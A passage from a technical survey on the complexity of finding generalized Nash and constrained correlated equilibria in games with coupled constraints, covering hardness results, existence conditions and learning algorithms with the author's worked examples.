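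In the general problem, one player chooses $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)$ and another chooses $y$ to maximise it, where $x$ and $y$ are each lists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. Bernasconi and colleagues look for a local equilibrium, a feasible pair from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a feasible move of length at most $\delta$ (here a distance, not a Slater margin). Every $\varepsilon$-GNE is a local equilibrium, so if local equilibria are hard to find, GNEs are too.

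The tractable case has shared constraints with a jointly convex feasible set, and an objective that is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. As in Rosen's theory, a GNE can then be found by solving a variational inequality over this fixed set. The inequality uses the vector

$$F(x,y) = \bigl(\nabla_x f(x,y),\, -\nabla_y f(x,y)\bigr),$$

whose two parts are the directions in which each player's own outcome gets worse fastest. For a convex-concave objective, $F$ is monotone: for any two points $z$ and $z'$, the product $(F(z) - F(z')) \cdot (z - z')$ is never negative. Standard algorithms solve monotone variational inequalities in polynomial time. The zero-sum game in the previous section, with the shared constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, belongs to this case.

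Bernasconi and colleagues show that the problem becomes PPAD-hard when the players have different constraints, even if the constraints are linear and the objective is bilinear, the simplest kind in which the players interact. A linear program finds a feasible pair, so the hardness does not come from feasibility, unlike in the example built from best replies.

Their proof begins with the problem of finding a list $z$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 such that

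$$(Dz + c)\cdot(z' - z) \ge -\rho \quad \text{for every other such list } z',$$

where $D$ is a matrix and $c$ a vector. Each coordinate of $z$ acts like a player in a larger game. If the $i$-th entry of $Dz + c$ is clearly positive, $z_i$ should be near 0, and if it is clearly negative, $z_i$ should be near 1. For example, with two coordinates and $Dz + c = (z_2 - \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12 - z_1)$, the first coordinate tries to differ from the second while the second tries to match the first. The only exact solution is $(1/2, 1/2)$ (author's calculation). With many coordinates and a general matrix, the problem is PPAD-hard because it can represent a network of two-player games.

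To turn this into a zero-sum game, let the minimising player choose $x$ freely and require the maximising player to choose $y = x$. The objective is

$$f(x,y) = x \cdot (Dy + c).$$

The maximising player has no freedom, because $y$ must copy $x$. The minimising player takes $y$ as given, so its outcome worsens in the direction $Dy + c$, which equals $Dx + c$. If it has no profitable move, $x$ solves the original problem. A reward for copying could not produce this effect in an ordinary zero-sum game, because the other player would gain as much by preventing the copying. A constraint on one player alone does not give the other that incentive.

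The result holds even when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are constants that do not shrink as $d$ grows and each partial derivative of $f$ stays below a constant. Allowing more error therefore does not make the problem easy until the error passes some fixed threshold. Bernasconi and colleagues also show that the approximate problem is in PPAD, provided that each player always has a feasible reply and the constraints allow an arbitrarily small violation. If no violation is allowed, a solution may not exist.

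The same idea works in a one-state Markov game (author's calculation). Let agent 1 receive $x^\top M y$ and agent 2 receive $-x^\top M y$, where $x$ and $y$ are now their action probabilities. Only agent 2 is constrained, and it must keep each of its probabilities within a small $\kappa$ of agent 1's. This satisfies the strong Slater condition, since copying agent 1 exactly leaves a slack of $\kappa$. In a GNE, agent 1's policy is a best reply to a policy very close to itself, so it is nearly a symmetric equilibrium of the game in which $M$ gives each agent's payoff for its own action (row) against the other's (column). Finding symmetric equilibria is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general two-agent matrix games. Finding a GNE of a zero-sum game with player-specific budgets can therefore be PPAD-hard even when the strong Slater condition holds.

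Shared, jointly convex constraints keep a problem tractable only if the objective is convex-concave. Bernasconi and colleagues credit Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis with the first hardness result, from 2021, for objectives that are neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$ and shared constraints that form a convex polytope. Bernasconi and colleagues prove hardness for a much simpler objective, quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. In their proof, the players share the constraint that each coordinate of $x$ must stay close to the matching coordinate of $y$. This constraint can stop the minimising player from moving in some directions, so the objective gives both players nearly the same incentives, and one player can move where the other cannot.

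The two results also differ in how far a player must be able to move for the problem to be hard. If players can move no farther than $\varepsilon/G$, where $G$ is the steepest rate at which the objective changes, no move can gain more than $\varepsilon$, so every feasible pair is a solution. The 2021 proof required moves about $d^{30}$ times longer than this, and the new proof reduces the factor to about $\sqrt d$. Bernasconi and Castiglioni later showed that, for sufficiently complicated objectives, the problem is PPAD-hard even without coupled constraints.

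A collision budget shared by two opponents lies between these cases. The constraint $pq \le b$ is shared, but its feasible set is not convex, so the tractable method does not apply. The Lagrangian game suggests that finding a GNE may be hard. Subtracting $\lambda c$ from each agent's reward makes the rewards sum to $-2\lambda c$, so the game is no longer zero-sum. With suitable rewards and costs, it can be any two-agent matrix game. This does not prove hardness, because an algorithm could look for a GNE with different multipliers. The difficulty does not arise in a one-state game if the cost is a sum of one term for each agent, since neither agent can affect the other's term (author's calculation).

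### When one agent moves first

Linear coupling also makes the leader-follower problem hard, though for a different reason. Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, study a leader that chooses $x$ to minimise the outcome, knowing that a follower will then choose the feasible $y$ that maximises it:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{y:\ Ax + By \le c} f(x,y).$$

They prove that this problem is NP-hard even if the objective is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, which would make it easy without the coupling. In their proof, the constraint forces $y = x/2$. The objective is

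$$\|x\|^2 + \tfrac12\, x^\top Q y - 4\|y\|^2 + d^\top x,$$

and substituting $y = x/2$ cancels the two squared terms, leaving $\tfrac14 x^\top Q x + d^\top x$. Here $d$ is a vector, and $Q$ is a matrix that makes this expression concave. Minimising a concave quadratic function over a box is a known NP-hard problem, because the minimum is at a corner and the number of corners grows exponentially.

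In the zero-sum game of the previous section, coupling made it an advantage to move first. For uncoupled choices, the max-min inequality rules this out:

$$\max_y \min_x f(x,y) \le \min_x \max_y f(x,y).$$

Tsaknakis and colleagues show that the inequality can fail when the players' constraints are coupled. Their example is $f = x^2 - y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1 and $x + y = 1$. If the minimising player moves first, it chooses $x = 0$, which forces $y = 1$ and gives $f = -1$. If the maximising player moves first, it chooses $y = 0$, which forces $x = 1$ and gives $f = 1$. The left side of the inequality is therefore $1$ and the right side is $-1$.

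If both players must respect $x + y = 1$, every pair on this line is a GNE, because neither player can move alone without breaking the constraint. A GNE is therefore easy to find, and the two leader-follower solutions are the GNEs that each leader likes best. In the NP-hard example, every feasible pair is also a GNE when the constraint is shared, including $x = y = 0$, but finding the one with the lowest outcome is still hard (author's calculation).

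The copying game from the previous subsection, where only the second player has a constraint, shows the difference between a GNE and a leader-follower solution. With two coordinates and $Dy + c = (y_2 - \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12 - y_1)$, the only GNE has $x = y = (1/2, 1/2)$ and an outcome of 0. A leader that knows it will be copied instead minimises $x \cdot (Dx + c) = (x_2 - x_1)/2$ by choosing $(1, 0)$, which gives an outcome of $-1/2$ (author's calculation). A leader-follower solution exists under the usual assumptions, but the problem can still be NP-hard because checking a solution means ruling out every better choice by the leader.

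### Known complexity, and its limits

In the table, "own" constraints are player-specific, and "with Slater" means the strong Slater condition holds. An asterisk marks entries that come from the author's calculations above.

| Constraints | Game and task | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nash equilibrium, two-agent matrix game | PPAD-complete |
| None | Equilibrium, two-agent zero-sum matrix game | Polynomial |
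| None | Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, single controller | PPAD-complete |
| One shared cost | Feasible joint policy, Markov game | Polynomial* |
| Several shared costs | Feasible joint policy, one state | NP-hard; polynomial with Slater* |
| Own, with Slater | Feasible joint policy, one state | PPAD-hard* |
| Shared or own, with Slater | Approximate GNE, finite discounted Markov game | PPAD-complete* |
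| Shared, jointly convex | GNE, convex-concave zero-sum game | Polynomial |
| Shared, jointly convex | Local equilibrium, objective quadratic in one player | PPAD-complete |
| Own, linear | Local equilibrium, bilinear zero-sum game | PPAD-complete |
| Linear, on the follower | Leader-follower solution, convex-concave objective | NP-hard |

The hardness entries concern the hardest games in each class. Many of those games encode logical circuits or large networks of smaller games, and a real traffic or energy problem may be very different. A game with few agents, states and actions may be small enough to search directly, as the two-action example is. Structure can also help, since independent agents approach an equilibrium at a polynomial rate in some constrained potential games.

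A problem that is hard to solve to within a very small error may still have a fast method for the larger error a designer would accept. Bernasconi and colleagues note that min-max problems over probability distributions have approximation schemes that run in slightly more than polynomial time, so they prove their constant-error results for lists of numbers between 0 and 1 instead.

The results imply that, if PPAD problems are as hard as most researchers believe, any efficient rules the agents follow will take a very long time to reach a GNE, or never reach one, in some games with coupled constraints. Otherwise, the rules would themselves be a fast algorithm for finding a GNE. A designer who relies on the agents being at a GNE therefore needs evidence about the particular game.

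## Correlated policies under coupled constraints

In a GNE, the agents randomise independently, so they cannot coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Nash equilibria are hard to compute even in games without constraints, where the usual solution is to let the agents correlate their actions. With coupled constraints, correlation can still raise the agents' rewards, but it no longer makes equilibria easy to compute in general.

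### A mediator's lottery

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a known distribution $z$ and tells each agent only its own part, $a_i$. No agent gains by replacing its recommendation with another action $a_i'$ if the others obey:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} z(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - r_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i,\ a_i,\ a_i'.$$

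Boufous and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, which resembles the junction. Two peaceful players get 8 each and two aggressive players get 0. If only one is aggressive, it gets 10 and the other gets 3. The mediator chooses with equal probability among the three joint actions in which at least one player is peaceful. A player told to be aggressive knows that the other will be peaceful, so it obeys. A player told to be peaceful thinks the other is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, so it expects 5.5 from obeying and 5 from disobeying. Each player averages 7, compared with 6 in the equilibrium where both randomise independently. The recommendations must be private, because a player who knew that both had been told to be peaceful would switch to being aggressive.

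In the two-action example, suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend action 1 or action 2 to both agents. The expected cost is 1/2, and each agent earns 3.5 on average. An agent gets 3 by obeying a recommendation of action 1, 4 by obeying a recommendation of action 2, and 2 by disobeying either, so neither agent would disobey even if it could ignore the budget (author's calculation). The best GNE is worse, and it is also harder to enforce because only the constraint stops either agent from gaining 0.33 by always choosing action 2.

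The lottery attains the dual value and so closes the duality gap of 0.414, which is what independence costs the agents.

### Which deviations does the budget allow?

To define the constrained version, let $\phi_i(b, a_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays $a_i$ when its recommendation is $b$. If the others obey, this modification changes the distribution of joint actions to

$$(\phi_i \circ z)(a_i, a_{-i}) = \sum_b \phi_i(b, a_i)\, z(b, a_{-i}).$$

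*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni et al., 2024) calls a modification $\phi_i$ of a distribution $z$ safe if $\phi_i \circ z$ satisfies agent $i$'s own constraints. A constrained correlated equilibrium is a distribution $z$ that satisfies everyone's constraints and from which no agent gains by a safe modification. If $z$ is a product policy, a modification only gives agent $i$ another independent policy, so the definition reduces to that of a GNE. Every GNE is therefore a constrained correlated equilibrium.

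A Phi-equilibrium is more general because it lets the modeller choose the set $\Phi_i$ of modifications available to each agent. The result is a correlated equilibrium if each agent may react to its recommendation, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if each agent must choose its deviation before seeing the recommendation. The coarse version allows fewer deviations, so it has at least as many equilibria.

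The definition must also specify whose constraints a deviation has to satisfy. The 2023 conference version of *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* mistakenly required a safe deviation to satisfy every agent's constraints. The corrected version requires it to satisfy only the deviating agent's constraints, the condition the paper's results already used. The same distinction separates shared from player-specific constraints in a GNE.

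Boufous and colleagues instead start from one set of feasible distributions that all agents share. They also allow an agent to replace each recommendation only with a fixed action, while Bernasconi and colleagues allow the agent to randomise. Without constraints this makes no difference, because some best modification is always deterministic. With a budget, a deterministic switch may exceed the limit even though switching only some of the time would stay within it.

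For example, suppose both agents in the two-action example independently choose action 2 with probability 0.6. If one agent always chose action 2, the cost would rise from 0.36 to 0.6, which is over the budget, and the agent's other deterministic modifications lower its reward. This pair of policies therefore passes the test of Boufous and colleagues. But an agent that switches to action 2 on only some of its "action 1" recommendations can choose action 2 with probability 0.833 and raise its reward by 0.187, so the pair fails the test of Bernasconi and colleagues (author's calculation).

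This difference matters when comparing existence results. Boufous and colleagues state that an equilibrium exists whenever the shared set of feasible distributions is compact and convex, but their equilibrium only has to withstand deterministic deviations. Bernasconi and colleagues assume that each agent always has a modification that satisfies its constraints with a fixed margin. A GNE then exists by Altman and Shwartz's theorem, and this GNE is also a constrained Phi-equilibrium.

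### A budget averaged over recommendations

Without constraints, one can check each recommendation separately, as in the first inequality of this section. A budget on expected cost links the recommendations, because an agent can offset a higher cost after one with a lower cost after another.

In an ordinary game, a lottery between two equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, but a lottery between two GNEs need not be. The two-action example has one GNE in which both agents always choose action 1, and another in which agent 1 always chooses action 2 and agent 2 does so half the time. If a mediator uses the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, the expected cost is 3/8, which is 1/8 below the budget of 1/2. Agent 2 can then switch to action 2 a third of the time when its recommendation is action 1. This raises the cost to 1/2 and the reward from 3 to about 3.17, so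 the lottery is not an equilibrium (author's calculation).

The set of constrained correlated equilibria is therefore not convex in general, as Bernasconi and colleagues show with another two-agent game.

A designer could require the budget to hold after every recommendation instead of on average. This would rule out the lottery that earns 3.5, because an agent whose recommendation is action 2 knows that the cost will be 1. The definitions above allow this lottery because they average the cost over the coin toss.

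### Correlation over time

In a Markov game, the mediator can draw a new joint action at every step, with probabilities that depend on the current state and time. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) studies a stronger notion for games without constraints, in which the mediator draws a complete policy for every agent before play begins and privately shows each agent its whole policy.

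Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, study finite-horizon games in which agents receive recommendations at each step. They let a deviating agent randomise and use the entire history of states and actions when modifying its recommendations. They prove that the equilibria stay the same if the modification may depend only on the time, the current state and the current recommendation. It is also enough to consider agents that pick one deterministic modification of this kind at random before play begins.

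If the other agents follow their recommendations, one agent's deviation problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) whose state combines the current state and the agent's recommendation (author's calculation). In a CMDP, remembering more of the history does not help, and randomizing over deterministic policies can achieve any feasible combination of expected reward and costs. Checking whether a given policy is an equilibrium therefore requires solving one linear program per agent.

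### When a correlated equilibrium exists

With player-specific constraints, an equilibrium may not exist even if policies can be correlated. In an example by Ni and colleagues, two agents each choose 1 or 2, and both earn 1 if they play $(1,2)$ and 0 otherwise. Agent 1's constraint requires $(1,1)$ at least half the time, and agent 2's requires $(1,2)$ at least a third of the time. In any feasible distribution, agent 2 can gain by always choosing 2. This violates agent 1's constraint, but agent 2 only has to satisfy its own, so no equilibrium exists.

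Ni and colleagues conclude that the strong Slater condition is necessary when constraints are player-specific. The example shows that a general theorem cannot drop the condition, though some games that violate it still have equilibria.

For shared constraints, they prove existence under a weaker condition. It concerns only feasible policies that use up at least one budget, and requires one of the following for each agent at each such policy:

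- The agent has a modification that satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- The agent could violate each constraint by some modification, but some lottery over all its deterministic modifications, with a positive probability on each, satisfies every constraint.

Their example has two agents with two actions each, and shared constraints that require each of the four joint actions to be played at least a quarter of the time. Only the uniform distribution is feasible, so neither agent can make the constraints hold with slack. But the second option holds, and the uniform distribution is an equilibrium.

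Allowing correlated policies helps the proof because it makes the feasible set convex. In the two-action example, the pairs of independent probabilities with $pq \le 1/2$ do not form a convex set, but the joint distributions with $z(2,2) \le 1/2$ do. In a Markov game, the occupation measures of feasible correlated policies form a convex set, and Ni and colleagues apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem inside it.

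The one-state case shows how the argument works when the constraints leave the agents some slack (author's calculation). At a feasible distribution $z$, let each agent choose a best safe modification $\phi_i$, and map $z$ to the average of the distributions $\phi_i \circ z$. Since the constraints are shared, every $\phi_i \circ z$ is feasible, and by convexity so is their average. Kakutani's theorem gives a $z$ that equals this average. Modifications by different agents change different parts of the joint action, so their order does not matter. An average of modifications with this property leaves $z$ unchanged only if each of them does. Obeying is therefore a best safe choice for every agent.

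The weaker condition extends the strong Slater condition less than it may appear to (author's calculation). Suppose one policy leaves room in the constraints, but agent $i$ cannot create any at another. As we move gradually from the first policy to the second, we reach one where the best agent $i$ can do is meet the constraints exactly. After agent $i$ makes that modification, the policy is feasible and uses up at least one budget, but agent $i$ still cannot create any room, so the first option fails there.

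The second option cannot help satisfy the condition when there is only one constraint. No modification by agent $i$ brings the cost below the budget, so a lottery that includes a modification above the budget must also exceed it. With a single shared budget and at least one feasible policy, the new condition is therefore equivalent to the strong Slater condition.

In the earlier example, the cost is 1 whenever at least one agent chooses action 2, and the budget is 1/4. If the mediator recommends $(1,1)$ with probability 3/4 and $(1,2)$ with probability 1/4, agent 2 uses the whole budget and agent 1 cannot reduce the cost, so the theorem of Ni and colleagues does not cover this game, although Rosen's theorem does. Ni and colleagues describe the strong Slater condition as an artifact of player-specific constraints, but their theorem needs it even for a single shared budget.

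### A primal-dual method

Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, propose an algorithm that uses Lagrange multipliers. They assume that every agent can always modify its part of the policy to satisfy its constraints with some slack, and prove that each agent's problem of choosing a modification then has no duality gap. This is consistent with the problem being a CMDP.

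In each round, the algorithm fixes the multipliers and finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of the resulting Lagrangian game. This game has no constraints, so the algorithm can use any method for unconstrained games. The algorithm then raises the multipliers of violated constraints and lowers those of constraints with unused budget, keeping all multipliers between zero and a ceiling. After $T$ rounds, it returns the policy from one round chosen uniformly at random.

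Chen and colleagues claim that the agents' expected gain from feasible deviations and the expected constraint violation are both bounded by a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term due to errors in the unconstrained step. When that step uses V-learning, a decentralised learning method, they give a sample complexity of order $H^9 S A^2 / \varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions available to any agent and $\varepsilon$ the target error. V-learning alone needs order $H^5 S A^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for a game without constraints.

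The two-action example shows that the claim about violations is false as stated (author's calculation). Suppose the unconstrained step returns "both choose action 2" whenever this is an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game, and "both choose action 1" otherwise. Both agents' multipliers start at 0 and rise to about 2, because the policy "both choose action 2" exceeds the budget. Above 2, the step returns "both choose action 1" and the multipliers fall. From then on, the rounds alternate between the two policies. A randomly chosen round therefore has a cost of 1, twice the budget, with probability about one half, however long the algorithm runs.

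The average cost over rounds does converge, to 1/2. If the mediator draws a new round at random every time the agents play, the result is close to the lottery that earns 3.5, which is an equilibrium. But in general, a lottery over policies from different rounds need not be an equilibrium. The multipliers that discourage deviations differ between rounds, and an agent may find a deviation that costs more in some rounds and less in others but stays within the budget on average. Bernasconi and colleagues raise the related objection that the algorithm satisfies the incentive conditions only in expectation. Since the set of equilibria is not convex, this does not guarantee that the agents are at an equilibrium.

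### Why correlation does not make the problem easy

The linear program that finds correlated equilibria of unconstrained matrix games fails under coupled constraints, because the set of safe deviations depends on $z$ itself.

Lagrange multipliers show what this does to the linear program (author's calculation). By the duality for a single agent, no safe modification improves on $z$ exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

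$$u_i(z) \ge u_i(\phi_i \circ z) - \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\bigl(c_{ij}(\phi_i \circ z) - b_{ij}\bigr) \quad \text{for every } \phi_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $c_{ij}$ are agent $i$'s expected reward and costs, and $b_{ij}$ are its budgets. For fixed multipliers, these conditions are linear in $z$. But the multipliers are unknown too, and the conditions multiply them by $z$. The equilibria form a union of convex sets, one for each choice of multipliers, and this union need not be convex. In the earlier lottery between two GNEs, agent 2's multiplier is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, so no single choice supports both.

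Bernasconi and colleagues prove that finding a constrained equilibrium that maximizes a given linear objective is NP-hard in general. Finding one that achieves any fixed fraction of the maximum is also NP-hard when the error allowed in the incentive conditions is small enough.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) show in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that even finding one correlated equilibrium under coupled constraints is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium without constraints.

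Their proof uses a copying constraint like the one in the previous section. In a simplified version with two agents, agent 1 receives $-B(a_1,a_2)$ and agent 2 receives $B(a_1,a_2)$. Agent 1 must choose each action as often overall as agent 2 does, and agent 2 has no constraint. Let $h$ be the vector of these common frequencies. The mediator may correlate their actions in any way that gives both agents the frequencies $h$.

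Agent 1 could ignore its recommendation and draw an action from $h$ independently, which would satisfy its constraint. Agent 2 could ignore its recommendation and use any distribution $y$. In equilibrium neither gains, so

$$-B(z) \ge -h^\top B h \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(z) \ge h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y,$$

where $B(z)$ is the expected value of $B$ under the mediator's distribution. When we add the inequalities, $B(z)$ cancels, leaving

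$$h^\top B h \ge h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y.$$

This condition requires $h$ to be a best reply to itself, as in a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and no longer involves the correlation between the agents. Finding such an $h$ is PPAD-hard for a general matrix $B$. Both deviations ignore the recommendation, so even coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute.

The full proof starts from polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour in a network and receives the sum of the payoffs. It replaces each player with a "left" and a "right" copy. Left copies play only against right copies, in zero-sum games, and each left copy must match the action frequencies of its right copy. Adding the incentive conditions over all the copies again cancels the terms that depend on correlation, and the frequencies of the right copies form an approximate Nash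 equilibrium of the original game. Without the matching constraints, a linear program could solve the new game in polynomial time.

To show that the problem is also in PPAD, Bernasconi and colleagues look only for equilibria in which the agents randomise independently. These are approximate GNEs, so the PPAD membership result from the previous section applies.

### How much precision, and how many agents?

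The problem is hard when the permitted errors in the incentives and constraints shrink polynomially with the size of the game. With many agents, it is hard even if each has only two actions and at most four constraints. It is also hard for a fixed number of agents with many actions. That number is two in the paper's introduction, but the full construction turns a two-player game into a four-player game. The simplified version above needs only two agents, and it still works if agent 1's frequencies only approximately match agent 2's (author's calculation).

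For a fixed number of agents and a constant error in the incentives, an algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, about $k^{\log k}$ for $k$ actions. If the hardest PPAD problems take exponential time, no algorithm can run much faster when the permitted constraint violation shrinks polynomially with $k$.

The reduction depends on player-specific constraints. If the right copies also had to respect the copying constraints, they could not deviate freely and the argument would fail. The proof therefore does not establish hardness for games where all constraints are shared, such as a limit on collisions that binds every vehicle (author's calculation).

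### Cases that remain tractable

*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* gives polynomial-time algorithms for several cases of matrix games with a fixed number of agents. If the number of constraints is also fixed, an algorithm can try a grid of multipliers and solve a linear program for each one. It returns an approximate equilibrium that maximises a given linear measure, such as total reward. A similar result holds if the number of actions is fixed instead. In the two-action example, where both numbers are small, such an algorithm can find a lottery that earns about 3.5.

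The problem also becomes easy if each agent's safe deviations do not depend on what the others do. This happens for coarse correlated equilibria when each agent's cost depends only on its own action, as when bidders in an auction have separate spending limits. The incentive conditions are then linear again, so a linear program finds the best equilibrium exactly. Agents that learn separately can also efficiently reach an approximate equilibrium.

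These algorithms do not apply directly to Markov games. Treating each deterministic policy as an action turns a Markov game into a matrix game, but the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

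## Classes of games in which an equilibrium can be found

No efficient learning rule is likely to reach a GNE in every game, but some classes of games have enough structure to make this possible. Potential games with shared constraints are the best understood of these. When an agent in such a game improves its own value, it also raises a potential common to all agents. The potential is bounded, so these improvements cannot continue forever.

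### Maximising the potential

Alatur and colleagues prove that in a constrained Markov potential game, a feasible product policy $\pi^*$ with the highest potential $\Phi$ is a GNE. Suppose agent $i$ could gain by switching to a feasible reply $\pi_i'$. Because the agents share the constraints, the new joint policy would be feasible for everyone, and its potential would be higher:

$$\Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) - \Phi(\pi^*) = V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) - V_i(\pi^*) > 0.$$

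This contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$. The proof fails for player-specific constraints. For example, the precaution game has the potential $-x_1 - x_2$ but no GNE when each agent has its own constraint (author's calculation).

A game is a potential game if all agents have the same reward, or if actions do not affect the transitions and the one-shot game in each state has a potential. Potentials are harder to find when agents have different rewards and influence the transitions. In a two-agent potential game, if agent 1 switches policy, the resulting change in $V_1 - V_2$ cannot depend on agent 2's policy. When vehicle 1 at the junction switches from going with probability 1/2 to always going, $V_1 - V_2$ rises by 0.05 if vehicle 2 always goes, but by only 0.009 if vehicle 2 waits while both vehicles are there (author's calculation). The junction is therefore not a potential game.

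Even in a potential game, maximising the potential is hard. Alatur and colleagues point out that the agents usually do not know the potential and that coupled constraints make the maximisation intractable. Maximisation is NP-hard even with a known common reward, one state, two agents and the strong Slater condition (author's calculation). The proof uses the network game, in which two agents pick person $v$ with probabilities $p_v$ and $q_v$. Both earn 1 if they pick two different people who know each other, and shared constraints require $p_v \le q_v + \kappa$ for every person, where $\kappa$ is tiny. Either agent can satisfy these constraints with slack by copying the other, so the strong Slater condition holds. The two sets of probabilities must be almost equal, so by the theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the highest reward is almost exactly $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest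 group of mutual acquaintances. Computing the maximum would therefore reveal $k$, which is NP-hard to find.

A GNE only has to withstand changes by one agent at a time, so an algorithm can find one without finding the maximum.

### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues propose coordinate ascent, which starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent solves to within $\varepsilon/2$ the CMDP it faces when the others keep their current policies, and computes how much it would gain by switching to that solution. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, only the agent with that gain switches. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

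Each switch keeps the joint policy feasible and raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose there are $n$ agents, the game lasts $H$ steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any joint policy can be turned into any other by replacing the agents' policies one at a time, and each of these $n$ replacements changes the potential by at most $H$. The potential can rise by at most $nH$, so the algorithm stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. With two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 240 rounds. When the algorithm stops, no agent's computed reply gains more than $\varepsilon/2$. The best reply is at most $\varepsilon/2$ better than the computed one, so no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ and the joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-GNE.

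The computed replies must be exactly feasible. Alatur and colleagues warn that the algorithm can get stuck at an infeasible policy if the CMDP solver tolerates small constraint violations.

The equilibrium the algorithm finds may not be a good one. In the two-action example, if both agents start by choosing action 2 half the time, the algorithm stops as soon as one of them switches to always choosing action 2. The reward rises from 2.75 to only 3, while the best GNE gives 3.086. Any feasible deterministic start also leads to a reward of 3. To reach the best GNE exactly, one agent would have to start by choosing action 2 with probability $1/\sqrt2$. The loss can be much larger. If both agents received 100 instead of 4 when both choose action 2, always choosing action 1 would still be a GNE with a reward of 3, while the best feasible policy would give more than 50 (author's calculation).

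The algorithm also needs a feasible starting policy. With a single shared cost, the agents can use a deterministic policy that minimises it. For several costs, Alatur and colleagues consider games in which each agent controls its own state and every cost is a sum of one term per agent. They propose that each agent separately minimise its largest expected cost, but this can fail when the budgets differ. If one policy has costs 0 and 1 and another has costs 0.6 and 0.6, the rule selects the second, but only the first satisfies budgets of 0 and 1. In these games, a single linear program over all the agents' occupation measures finds a feasible policy whenever one exists (author's calculation).

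### Learning the transitions

If the agents do not know the transition probabilities, they have to estimate them from samples. Alatur and colleagues first assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, action and step the agents choose. The number of samples needed to find an $\varepsilon$-GNE with high probability is then, up to logarithmic factors, of order

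$$\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8 \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3 \zeta^2}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A_i|$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions, and $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, the margin in the strong Slater condition. The bound depends on $\sum_i |A_i|$, not on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Without a simulator, the agents learn by playing, and they may need to respect the budget while they learn. The bound for this kind of safe exploration is

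$$\frac{n\,|S|^2 H^{10} \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^5 c^2}.$$

The analysis assumes that for every feasible policy of the others, each agent has a reply that stays at least $c$ below the budget, where $0 < c \le \zeta$. Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples needed by 8 with a simulator and by 32 without one. Both sample bounds are for a single constraint because the CMDP solvers that Alatur and colleagues use can handle only one.

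In the first experiment, two agents with known transitions cross a four-by-four grid in six steps and share the rewards they collect. They incur a cost of 1 if they meet anywhere except at the start or the target, and the budget is 0.1. Averaged over 20 runs, the possible gains fall to zero while the cost rises from 0 to about 0.1. By contrast, solving the Lagrangian dual can return a policy under which the agents always collide.

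The second experiment has eight agents, two steps, and a safe and an unsafe state. Agents earn more by choosing the same action as others, but crowding can move the game to the unsafe state. Crowding in the unsafe state at the first step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.5. The game starts in the unsafe state half the time, so the expected cost cannot exceed 0.5 and the constraint, as described, rules out no policy. The game is also not an exact potential game, because one agent's first action can determine the state in which the others choose their second actions (author's calculation). The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can stop in a game outside the class for which Alatur and colleagues prove convergence, but it does not test how the algorithm handles a budget.

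### Learning at the same time

Taking turns to update requires coordination, which may be unrealistic for competitors. Jordan and colleagues study independent learning, in which all agents update at the same time and each observes only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost.

Both the potential and the expected cost are nonconvex functions of the policies, so Jordan and colleagues replace the problem with a series of easier ones. With rewards to be maximised, the next joint policy solves

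$$\max_\pi\ \Phi(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi - \pi^{(t)}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi - \pi^{(t)}\|^2 + \beta \le b.$$

The squared distance discourages large changes. If $\eta$ is small enough, it also makes the objective concave and the constraint convex, so each step has a single solution. The squared distance and the small margin $\beta$ both tighten the constraint, so an exact solution is always within the original budget.

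The agents approximate each solution with an inner loop of gradient steps. If the estimated cost is within a tolerance of the limit, every agent follows the gradient of its own reward. Otherwise every agent follows the gradient that lowers the cost. No agent needs to know the potential, because the gradient of agent $i$'s value with respect to its own policy equals that of the potential. The tolerance shrinks over the inner loop, so the policies tried during the loop may exceed the budget. The analysis also assumes a little coordination, in that all agents draw the same random number when they choose which inner step to keep.

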